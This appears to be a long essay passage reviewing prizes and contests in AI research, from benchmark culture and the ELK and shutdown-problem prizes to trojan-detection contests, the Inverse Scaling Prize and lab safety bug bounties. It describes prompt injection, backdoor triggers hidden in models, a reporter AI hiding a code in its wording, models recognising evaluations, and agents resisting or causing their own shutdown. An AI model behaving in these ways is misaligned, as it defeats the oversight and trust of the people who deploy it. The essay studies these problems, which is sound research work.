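The ratio leaves out prestige, which led IBM to build Deep Blue and has led laboratories to advertise ARC scores that could not win them money. It is also the wrong comparison for judging whether contests displace safety work. A contest harms safety work if it attracts people who would otherwise have done that work, and there are few such people. The 2025 ARC contest had 1,455 teams, more than twice the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers.

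If one team in fifty included someone who would otherwise have been working on safety, and the contest took three months of that person's time, the loss would be about seven years of work, or a little over 1% of what 600 people do in a year. One in fifty is a guess, and probably a high one, since nobody has identified a contestant who gave up safety research to enter. The start-ups that changed their plans for ARC are not known to have dropped any safety research either.

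### How AI came to run on scores

Prizes belong to a wider habit of judging AI research by scores. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this habit to DARPA in the 1980s, using 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers. For decades DARPA had given large grants to a few eminent researchers and asked little in return. According to a history the paper quotes, grantees kept a "code of silence" about one another's failures, so programme managers judged the work partly by how nervous the speakers looked. Commercial AI products then failed to perform as promised, and funding dried up in the late 1980s.

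In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a new way to fund speech recognition research. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before, the most accurate team would get the grant, and everyone would share their methods. This was in effect an inducement prize with a hidden test and research funding as the reward. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat one built from hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won easily, which settled a years-long debate between the two approaches.

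Similar contests spread to translation, image recognition and other fields. Eventually a paper usually had to beat the best existing score to get into a major machine-learning conference. Koch and Peterson argue that this narrowed the field, because a researcher's safest plan was to slightly improve the current best method. After a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, papers on neural networks surged, while the number on rival methods stayed flat.

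Some of those rivals, such as decision trees, were easier for people to inspect. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, is now the largest kind of safety work in both paper counts. It is partly an attempt to recover the ease of inspection that the field gave up in pursuit of accuracy. The trade-off may still have been worthwhile, since decision trees could not have held a conversation. Koch and Peterson think nobody can say whether a field organised this way is better or worse at producing knowledge.

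People also read more into a score than the test supports. The early DARPA contests tested a specific job, such as transcribing speech. ImageNet's creators hoped to map "the entire world of objects", and researchers cited progress on it as progress towards general-purpose AI. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examines ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and argues that no finite dataset can represent vision or language in general. The makers of these collections mostly used the tasks that were available, without a theory of understanding to guide the choice.

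In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) extend the complaint about tests to the goal behind them. They argue that researchers disagree about what artificial general intelligence is, so using the same name makes them falsely appear to agree on where the field should go. The name also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, and lets companies treat economic value as a scientific aim. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals instead. Chollet meant his puzzles to encourage new ideas, but they doubt that this benefit outweighs the publicity-driven chase for high scores that followed.

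Their point about vagueness is good, but it also supports benchmarks like ARC. Anyone can check whether a system has solved a puzzle, but no one can check a company's claim that it is close to general intelligence. Uncheckable claims were the norm before shared tests. Raji and colleagues quote the organisers of a face recognition programme that began in 1993, who found that most research groups had reported results on their own images, so nobody could tell which method was best. In 2024 the statistician David Donoho argued that shared data, shared code and open competition speed up science because each team can immediately check and build on the others' work.

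### Where nobody agrees on the score

In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) accept that defence for capabilities but reject it for alignment. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is marking, and the rules of Go are fixed before play begins, but whether a system is aligned depends on standards that people still have to work out and may go on disputing. Researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions of alignment, and have shown that some reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. If the field adopts an alignment benchmark anyway, it will make rapid progress towards whichever definition became popular first.

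Lotfi and colleagues answer the objection that benchmarks have worked extremely well so far by arguing that the contests chose among ideas people had developed elsewhere. A few researchers kept working on neural networks through long periods when other methods scored better, and the contests later rewarded that work. Lotfi and colleagues add that safety research may not have a comparable stock of old ideas to draw on, and they concede that nobody can observe the ideas a scoring system has discouraged. Their example also shows that unfashionable work can survive under benchmarks, as neural networks did for 25 years after DARPA's first speech contest.

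In a 2024 study, Ren and colleagues called presenting capability gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". They found that a test of everyday morality mostly measured general capability, so a laboratory could improve its "safety" result just by training a larger model. Newer work has looked for qualities that don't automatically improve with capability. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents became much more accurate in two years but hardly more consistent, which suggests that consistency is one of these qualities.

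Safety researchers also tend to work on what they can score. Silva found that 93.8% of safety papers used automated metrics, while 0.8% drew on systems in actual use. Her main concern is harm to Black people, which other researchers have documented largely by studying people and deployed systems. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. The same preference may affect which safety problems researchers choose. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, is easy to score because an attack either gets a forbidden answer or doesn't, and it accounted for 422 papers. Scheming and deception, where a model hides its goals, accounted for 14.

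The gap exists partly because research on deception often appears outside the conferences. The subject is also young, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 34 papers on it by extending the count into 2026. Bengio and colleagues warn that an advanced system might behave differently when it is being evaluated, so a good score on a test for deception could mean either that the system is honest or that it has recognised the test. Lotfi and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for deception and much weaker for red-teaming.

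### What companies buy and sell

A company that wants a more capable model can spend more on computing and data and be fairly confident of getting one. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that the improvement might shrink "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. Bengio and colleagues write that more computing power alone will not solve the main problems in safety. A manager with a billion dollars to spend this year can therefore spend it more easily on capability.

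Lack of money is only part of what holds safety research back. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists which areas of safety and security research were important, and where an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Of the 53 who answered, 52 named at least one area that met both conditions. Most were rating their own specialities, so they had reason to be optimistic. Even so, $10 million is less than five hours of OpenAI's research spending. Eight areas were important but needed more than that, including ways to find out what a model knows but does not reveal. The survey also reports a shortage of researchers with the right skills, which no company can fix within a budget year.

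Sales give companies another reason to favour capability. According to R&D World, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in late May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, mainly because businesses were adopting its models and its programming tool, Claude Code. The increase is more than a thousand times the $28 million in prizes. Businesses want a programming tool to handle harder jobs, but they also notice when its code fails, so their spending supports some work on reliability as well as capability. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that newer agents break fewer rules, though customers presumably also want consistency, which has not improved much.

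Customer demand supports alignment work much less than capabilities work, because customers can hardly judge alignment. In the model of competing tasks, a market this lopsided can eliminate the neglected work before anyone offers a prize. Companies now have most of the influence over which kind of work gets done. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits industry with more than 90% of the notable AI models produced in 2025.

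Investors expect those companies to keep growing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reported that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. Anthropic was making money by 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. By his reading of its share prospectus, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its research. If that reading is right, Anthropic expects to need capability work to stay in business, as well as to make the products it sells.

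Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives its directors grounds to spend money on safety that customers would not pay for, but it sets no amount. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, which a document written to sell shares would probably do whatever the directors intended.

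## Prizes for alignment ideas

Customers pay little for alignment, so a few donors have tried to fund it with prizes. Since no computer could score the entries, the donors asked contestants to submit written ideas and had alignment researchers judge them. Three such contests ran between 2017 and 2023, and no entrant solved alignment or any of the narrower problems the organisers set.

### The AI Alignment Prize

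In November 2017 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev offered $5,000 for new work on aligning AI that is smarter than people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, supplied the money and had the final say. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) accepted technical, philosophical and strategic ideas of any length if the author posted them publicly, and warned that they would judge "subjectively". So many people entered that the organizers tripled the prize money and ran three more rounds.

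| Round ended | Entries | Winners | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The rounds add up to $60,000, although the LessWrong page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists the total as $50,000. LessWrong is the online forum where most of the entries appeared.

The top prize in 2017 went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, for classifying the ways in which a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises for it. In a comment on the announcement of the results (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*), he said that the piece had sat a fifth written in his drafts for months. He said he would probably not have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it got him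 writing in public. Another researcher soon worked with him to turn it into a formal paper.

Other awards led to less new work. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the next first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, a reader asked what was gained by rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that he wanted good alignment work to be funded consistently. He also thought that paying only for work the prize had caused would push every winner to claim it had caused theirs.

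After the final round, someone who worked on LessWrong observed that none of the winners seemed to have a full-time job outside alignment, and that they either already worked on it or had enough financial support to focus on it. Alexander Turner replied that he had spent five to ten hours a week on his first winning entry while doing coursework and research on molecule design. The entry was about limiting an AI to approved kinds of change in its surroundings. But he was already trying to enter the field, since he had started the entry for an application to an AI safety research centre.

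Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI won $7,500, the largest award in the June 2018 round that Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) judged, for an overview of her research programme. She said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she usually published only theorems. The overview had some influence. ALTER, a research non-profit, later offered $50,000 for the best contribution to the same programme submitted before October 2023, and said it might also offer the winner a research job.

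Entries fell by three quarters over the year. Some people had tried once for the novelty, and one said the winning entries looked so polished that newcomers gave up. An organiser thought nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and that the prize needed more prestige, which was hard to create. Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the contest in *Announcement*, saying it had "stimulated a lot of good work" but was not worth continuing in that form. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons, but a reader later looked for the write-up and could not find it.

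### The diamond in the vault

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. In early 2022, when he and Mark Xu were its only staff, ARC ran a contest on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

ARC's example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI called the *predictor* takes a plan for operating the vault's locks and traps, and predicts what the security camera will show. People pick a plan whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have information about the picture in its internal state. ARC therefore wanted to train a *reporter*, which reads that state and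 answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

People can grade the reporter only on cases that they understand, and two very different reporters would get full marks on those:

- A *direct translator* finds out from the predictor's state what really happened, and says so.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the tampering fools people, so people cannot label those cases correctly. If the graders sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator. Contestants had to propose a training method that would produce the direct translator.

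ARC judged proposals as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that method would still produce a human simulator. For example, a builder might penalise complicated reporters, on the grounds that imitating a person is complicated. The breaker answers that the predictor might represent the room as billions of particles, in which case finding the diamond among them would be even more complicated. A single conceivable failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method.

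*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), listed known counterexamples and offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that survived all of them. A proposal could win even if ARC already knew why it failed, as long as that reason was not on the list. The top prize of $50,000 was for a promising idea that ARC had not considered or that took a new insight to refute.

The largest award in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* was $20,000 to Sam Marks. He proposed penalising reporters whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The diamond goes missing every time, so a direct translator gives the same answer each time, while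 a human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. ARC replied that the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to make sudden jumps.

Over half the winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, because true answers should help more than a person's mistaken beliefs. The breaker first replied that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. ARC gave $1,000 honourable mentions to proposals that this defeated. Better versions restricted the wording, so the breaker had to suppose that the reporter would hide its code in made-up facts that nobody could check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC counted that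 as a new counterexample and awarded prizes to those proposals.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had a counterexample for every main family of proposals. Xu guessed soon afterwards that the full problem had about a one in three chance of being solvable. In a later paper, ARC addressed a different open question, which it described as central to its approach: how to formalise the assumption that quantities are independent until someone finds a link.

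One participant complained that it would be more natural to rank methods by how much they reduce the risk than to discard any that could conceivably fail. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, defended the strict test in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). He argued that alignment theorists have few ways to tell whether they are making progress, and can spend years on ideas that only seem important. They can at least learn something from a test that rejects most ideas within days. The test is therefore a good way to teach people the problem, though perhaps a worse way to choose a method for a real system.

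### Goal misgeneralisation and shutdown

The AI Alignment Awards, funded by Open Philanthropy, set two problems in November 2022. One was *goal misgeneralisation*, which happens when a system remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known video game experiment, a program was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran skilfully to the far right and often ignored it.

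The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. An agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and a reason to get the button pressed if it expects to achieve more by being off. To remove both reasons, designers would have to make the agent expect to achieve exactly as much either way in every situation.

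AI Alignment Awards advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected to pay most winners between $1,000 and $20,000. It says it received 118 entries and gave seven final prizes, which add up to $61,000, as well as honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two sensible-looking rules for such an agent conflict. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how:

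| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Under one rule, when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected score. It therefore prefers A to B, and C to D. The other rule is meant to stop the agent from giving up score to change its chance of shutdown. If one action scores higher than another both with a shutdown and without one, the agent should prefer it. It therefore prefers B to C, and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so any solution to the shutdown problem has to break at least one of the rules.

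The largest award, $16,000, went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He proved that, under fairly weak conditions, more useful agents will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown in more situations. He proposed dropping the condition that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is so evenly balanced between them that a tiny bonus would decide it. People often violate this condition. For example, someone torn between two careers may still be torn after one employer adds $100 to the salary. Thornley wanted agents to have this attitude to being shut down earlier or later, so that a small gain from delay would give them no reason to interfere. He suggested training for it by putting an agent in the same environment many times and rewarding it for varying its choices evenly. One of the judges, Nate Soares, called the entry "a great start", and Thornley and colleagues have since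 tried the method on small simulated agents.

Soares and his fellow judges awarded prizes for promise as well as results. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for work on goal misgeneralisation. John Wentworth, one of the judges, said that the proposal itself was not particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but he was impressed by how well Ruthenis understood part of the problem. A paper by Anthropic researchers won $6,000. They had used language models to write tests of other models' behaviour and found that larger models more often repeated the user's opinions. They would almost certainly have written the paper without the contest.

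### New people, spare time or solutions

| | AI Alignment Prize | ELK prizes | AI Alignment Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | about 100 | 197 | 118 |
| Paid | $60,000 | $274,000 | about $66,000 |
| Paid per entry | about $600 | about $1,400 | about $560 |

These sums mostly bought cheap spare time from people already interested in alignment. Karnofsky, whose proposals would have won $15,000 if he had not been ineligible as a board member, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. If the average ELK proposal took 20 hours, ARC got about two years of full-time work for the price of perhaps one or two researchers. But the work came in short pieces, from people who mostly repeated ideas ARC had already tried.

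Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made a similar point in a quick 2022 study. It suggested that a large salary might be a better use of the money because it buys someone's full attention, whereas a contest may buy ten hours of work that lead nowhere. A commenter on *We Should Run More EA Contests*, a post about prizes within the effective altruism movement, admitted to spending a few hours on a writing prize just to "buy a raffle ticket".

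Finding people was a better reason to run these contests, and the organisers said so. Karnofsky wrote that the ELK contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires", and AI Alignment Awards said its main target audience was people who had never done alignment research. Some cases are encouraging. One ELK winner, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award made them want to try harder. Another participant invited a friend to Berkeley to work on the problem, and she later became a research resident at Anthropic. Ruthenis won an ELK prize the year before his $11,000 award.

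Jacob Hilton and Beth Barnes, who both won ARC prizes, later worked there. But both had already worked at OpenAI, as Christiano had, so ARC hardly needed a contest to find them. Nobody seems to have compared entrants with similar people who did not enter, as Sigurdson did for the driverless car races. The contests clearly gave some newcomers a way into the field, but it is impossible to say how many would have found another way in.

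Judging took a lot of time in a field with few experts. At one hour per proposal, reading the ELK entries would have taken one person about five weeks, and ARC had two researchers. ARC admitted that its standards had shifted between the two halves of the contest and that it had no time to correct mistakes.

The choice of judges also affects what people submit. Two machine-learning researchers criticised the panel for the AI Alignment Awards, one of them after finding that its four members had only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference in total. The organisers replied that they had chosen some of the few people who had thought hard about these problems. Another critic, who had published on the shutdown problem, associated two of the judges with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals, which also mattered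 to entrants who wanted to win. According to Rethink Priorities, Xu himself thought that contestants should know what a winning proposal requires, and not just that five researchers will have to believe in it.

Open Philanthropy ran a related essay contest in 2023 to find arguments that might change its mind about the timing and dangers of advanced AI. It received 135 entries and paid $225,000 in total for the six winning ones. In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) still doubted that anyone could specify a solution to alignment well enough for a technical prize. He thought expert panels could judge more loosely defined prizes, but that this would take up the experts' time and entrants might learn to look good to the judges. Someone who replied was more hopeful about using prizes to spot talent. They recalled that the winner of an essay competition run by the forecasting company Manifold and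 the newsletter ChinaTalk got a job as an editor, and said that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had recently offered an essay prize with the same aim. Patel also helped run a $50,000 contest to find a trigger hidden in a language model, which needed no panel because an answer was either right or wrong.

Grants have become a larger source of money for alignment ideas. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is funding 60 alignment projects. The funded researchers get paid whether or not their ideas work, so they can spend months on a problem that an unpaid contestant would have to fit into evenings.

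## Contests to find faults in AI systems

The panels that judged alignment ideas had to guess whether a proposal would work. Failures are much easier to judge. If a program labels a clear photograph of a bird as a bicycle, anyone can see the mistake at once. Several sponsors have therefore paid people to find failures in AI systems, or to build systems in which nobody else could find one. A proven mistake is about as easy to understand as a won chess match, so these contests give safety researchers results they can show the public.

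### Google's bird or bicycle

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced a contest run by Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model fail. In most earlier research, attackers could make only small changes to existing images, but Google's contest would accept any picture.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules for a contest between defenders and attackers of image classifiers. A defender submits a program that looks at a picture and answers "bird", "bicycle" or nothing. To prevent it from winning by never answering, the program must answer for at least 80% of a hidden set of ordinary pictures and get all of those answers right. It may decline to answer any picture that an attacker sends, but it is eliminated if it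 gives one wrong answer on a picture that every human judge finds unambiguous. Attackers get the program's code and the trained network. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool, and the other half would go to attackers in small sums. The paper left the size of the pool to be decided later.

Before opening the contest, Google ran a warm-up in which defenders faced three fixed sets of attacks. Google's baseline, a standard image classifier, got every ordinary picture right but only 1.6% of those in one attack set. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a defence that scored 100% on everything. On the contest's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers still say that they are verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. But the contest's code repository, Open Philanthropy's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*,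 last changed in September 2020. The contest almost certainly never opened, so nobody won the prize.

Brown and colleagues had predicted that the warm-up would attract "uninteresting defenses" that worked only against the three known attacks. Only the warm-up ran, so the contest measured resistance to known attacks, the ability they cared about least.

### Tasks that larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022–23 paid for evidence of failures in language models without requiring a fix. Language models usually improve as developers train them with more computing power. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the contest as a search for tasks on which the models get worse instead, in the hope of learning where training goes wrong. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions with answers, plots of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored on them, and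 an argument that the task mattered.

The organisers then ran the questions on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so entrants could not win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions to check the answer key, because anyone can make larger models look worse by marking the right answers as wrong.

| Tier | Prizes offered | Value of each | Prizes awarded |
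|---|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | 1 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Second prize | 5 | $20,000 | 0 |
| Third prize | 10 | $5,000 | 11 |

The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds and paid out $55,000 of its $250,000 prize pool. In one winning task, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision. In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, for an average loss of $46.70. He bets anyway and wins. In each of the ten worked examples before this question, good bets had won and bad bets had lost. Small models answered at random, while larger ones followed the pattern and wrongly rated David's decision as good.

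McKenzie and colleagues withheld the larger prizes mainly because no entry showed convincingly that its failure would matter in the real world. Contests that pay for failures are prone to this problem, because clear but harmless failures are much easier to find than clear and important ones. If the contest had not offered larger prizes, contestants would have had no reason to look for the important ones.

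Many of the findings did not hold for larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose on one. When the researchers put one solved example before each question, performance no longer fell steadily on any of the four tasks where it had kept falling.

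Wei and colleagues suggest that scores fall and then recover as models grow because many of the tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. One question asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A small model guesses. A medium-sized one knows that beagles are dogs but overlooks the "not" and answers "dog". A large enough model should notice the "not". They warn that a recovery does not mean a task is solved, since on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. GPT-4 later did well on the betting task, but did worse than every GPT-3 model at ending a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word.

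On one task, the trend went the other way. Larger models at first got better at copying out a sentence as instructed, then got worse because they started to obey commands written inside the sentence. This weakness is called *prompt injection*, and it is a serious risk for an agent that reads strangers' emails. McKenzie and colleagues thought it was among the weaknesses most likely to keep getting worse as models grow, and AI companies now pay outsiders to report cases of it. The contest also led to further research, including *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they spend longer reasoning.

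### Hidden triggers

A *trojan*, or backdoor, is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Trojans suit contests because the organisers plant them and so know the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer for a model that might have learned to deceive by itself.

In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, contestants had to identify which image classifiers contained a trojan. They did much better than existing methods, but no more than 18 teams entered the detection task, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later contest. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) then applied a linear classifier, one of the simplest statistical methods, to the networks' weights, both for this contest and for TrojAI, a detection programme funded by the US intelligence agencies.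 Such a method learns from many networks already labelled as clean or trojaned, which a company checking a single model from an unknown supplier would not have. TrojAI's evaluators had a similar worry, and the first question they set themselves in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) was how far the submitted detectors had over-specialised in the contest's own examples.

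The 2023 challenge was harder. The organisers hid 1,000 triggers in one language model, told contestants what each one made the model write, and asked them to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best teams recovered about 16%, roughly what they could have got by guessing sentences similar to the sample triggers. Teams were much more successful at finding other inputs that produced the same outputs, so they could show that the model was unsafe without finding the hidden triggers.

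A smaller contest tested whether contestants' tools could help people recognise a planted trigger. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $4,000 to anyone who could beat the organisers' own method. With that method, 100 people had chosen the right answer out of eight 49% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The organisers accepted four entries, one of which set a new record.

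In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three large models, in a $50,000 contest that Dwarkesh Patel helped to run. Contestants could download a small warm-up model. They could send messages to the large models through Jane Street's servers and read some of those models' internal signals. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the contestant tushard, summarises the results that Jane Street later published. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

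The organisers knew exactly what they had planted, but the answers were less clear-cut than they had intended. The warm-up model was supposed to recite the golden ratio on seeing the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so when someone just mentioned pi. Contestants also reported odd behaviour unrelated to the triggers, such as a model suddenly answering in German. Any large model does some strange things, so someone who finds one cannot easily tell whether it was planted.

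*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, written by an astrophysicist who took part, describes solving the first large model on the last day. Jane Street had not said that the models were altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, a public model with 671 billion parameters, but he worked it out and compared them with the original. He wondered whether anyone could have solved them without an original to compare. This matters in practice because a company that suspects a supplier of tampering may never see a clean version.

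### Finding and repairing software flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) used AI to look for faults in ordinary software. Teams built programs to find and repair security flaws without human help. The programs worked on real open-source code, which much of the internet depends on. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, says the scoring rewarded finding a flaw, proving it was real and fixing it, as well as speed and accuracy. Reporting harmless code as dangerous therefore lowered a team's score.

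DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven best teams in a semifinal in August 2024. The top three teams in the final a year later won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, and DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for teams that got their tools into use in critical software. These sums total $23.9 million, more than three times the purse for the three driverless races. The winner, Team Atlanta, drew its members from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities.

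The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in the code so that they could count how many the teams missed. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams' programs together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal, and repaired 43. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, and correcting the number to 63 raised the share found from 77% to 86%. The 54 flaws are the combined total for seven teams, so a single program probably found fewer.

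The programs also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied repairs for 11. CyberScoop reported that all 11 were in Java code and that the teams repaired none of the six real flaws in C code.

The contest rewarded much of what makes security work useful, because teams had to show that a flaw existed and then remove it. It also produced tools that others could use, since all seven teams agreed to release their systems. Its relation to AI safety is more complicated, because programs that find flaws quickly help attackers as well as defenders, and attackers can skip the repair. Anthropic delayed the public release of its Claude Mythos model in 2026 because it did so well in the company's tests of cyberattack ability.

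### Bounties at the laboratories

Software companies have long run *bug bounties*, standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a study written in 2023, notes that 22 people had each earned more than $1 million through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. AI companies have extended the idea to harmful behaviour by their models.

OpenAI ran an early contest in 2022 for feedback on ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for its models. A researcher told Rethink Priorities that the entries supplied more examples of known problems but revealed no new kind of failure. The researcher blamed the contest's design and suggested that entrants submit a set of examples that all point to one underlying fault.

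In June 2026 a critic of the current programmes compared them in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. At the time, the main offers were:

| Programme | Reward | What it paid for | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general safety | $250 or more | Agents that cause harm or leak private information | Excluded most cases of a model producing forbidden text |
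| OpenAI, biology | $25,000 | One technique that defeats the safeguards on all five test questions | By application, under a confidentiality agreement, for about three months |
| Anthropic | Up to $35,000 | New techniques that defeat its safeguards on biological weapons | By application or invitation, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Up to $20,000 | Agents that take harmful actions or leak private information | Excluded cases of a model producing forbidden text |

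The critic found that OpenAI's general programme had rewarded only six reports, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI (2026) announced its public launch on 25 March 2026. If the later date is right, the six awards came in ten weeks rather than eleven months, which is less discouraging. The critic thought the most likely reason for the low number was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also suggested that too few people might know about the programme, or that the company might be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

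The critic objected mainly to a rule that a failure must recur in at least half of attempts. An attack that rarely works can still do a lot of damage. If a malicious web page takes control of one visiting agent in twenty, it will hijack about 50 of the first 1,000. The critic wanted a much lower threshold, or none, because a terrorist would need a model's safeguards to fail only once.

OpenAI states the 50% rule only for attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks somebody's agent. For other reports, the critic quotes rules that accept less reliable attacks if the harm is serious, though the person reporting must show that the result was not a fluke. A threshold also makes reports easier to check. If a failure happens half the time, ten attempts will almost certainly reproduce it, but one that happens 1% of the time may take hundreds. A company could automate most of those attempts, so ease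 of checking seems a weak reason to refuse a report of serious harm.

The post also asked for higher maximum rewards for the worst failures, easier entry for people without a track record in the field, and published examples of accepted and rejected reports. No laboratory seems to have replied publicly.

Secrecy is harder to judge. A company has good reason not to publish a working method of getting a model to help with biological weapons. But Rethink Priorities had pointed out that people already probe models for fun and publish what they find, and that a bounty with a confidentiality clause could pay them to keep their findings private. It also thought that striking examples of failure could persuade politicians to take AI risks seriously. If a bounty is confidential, only the company learns about the fault, which removes much of the benefit of paying people to find failures. A company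 could publish how many reports it received, how serious they were and how long it took to respond, without describing any attack.

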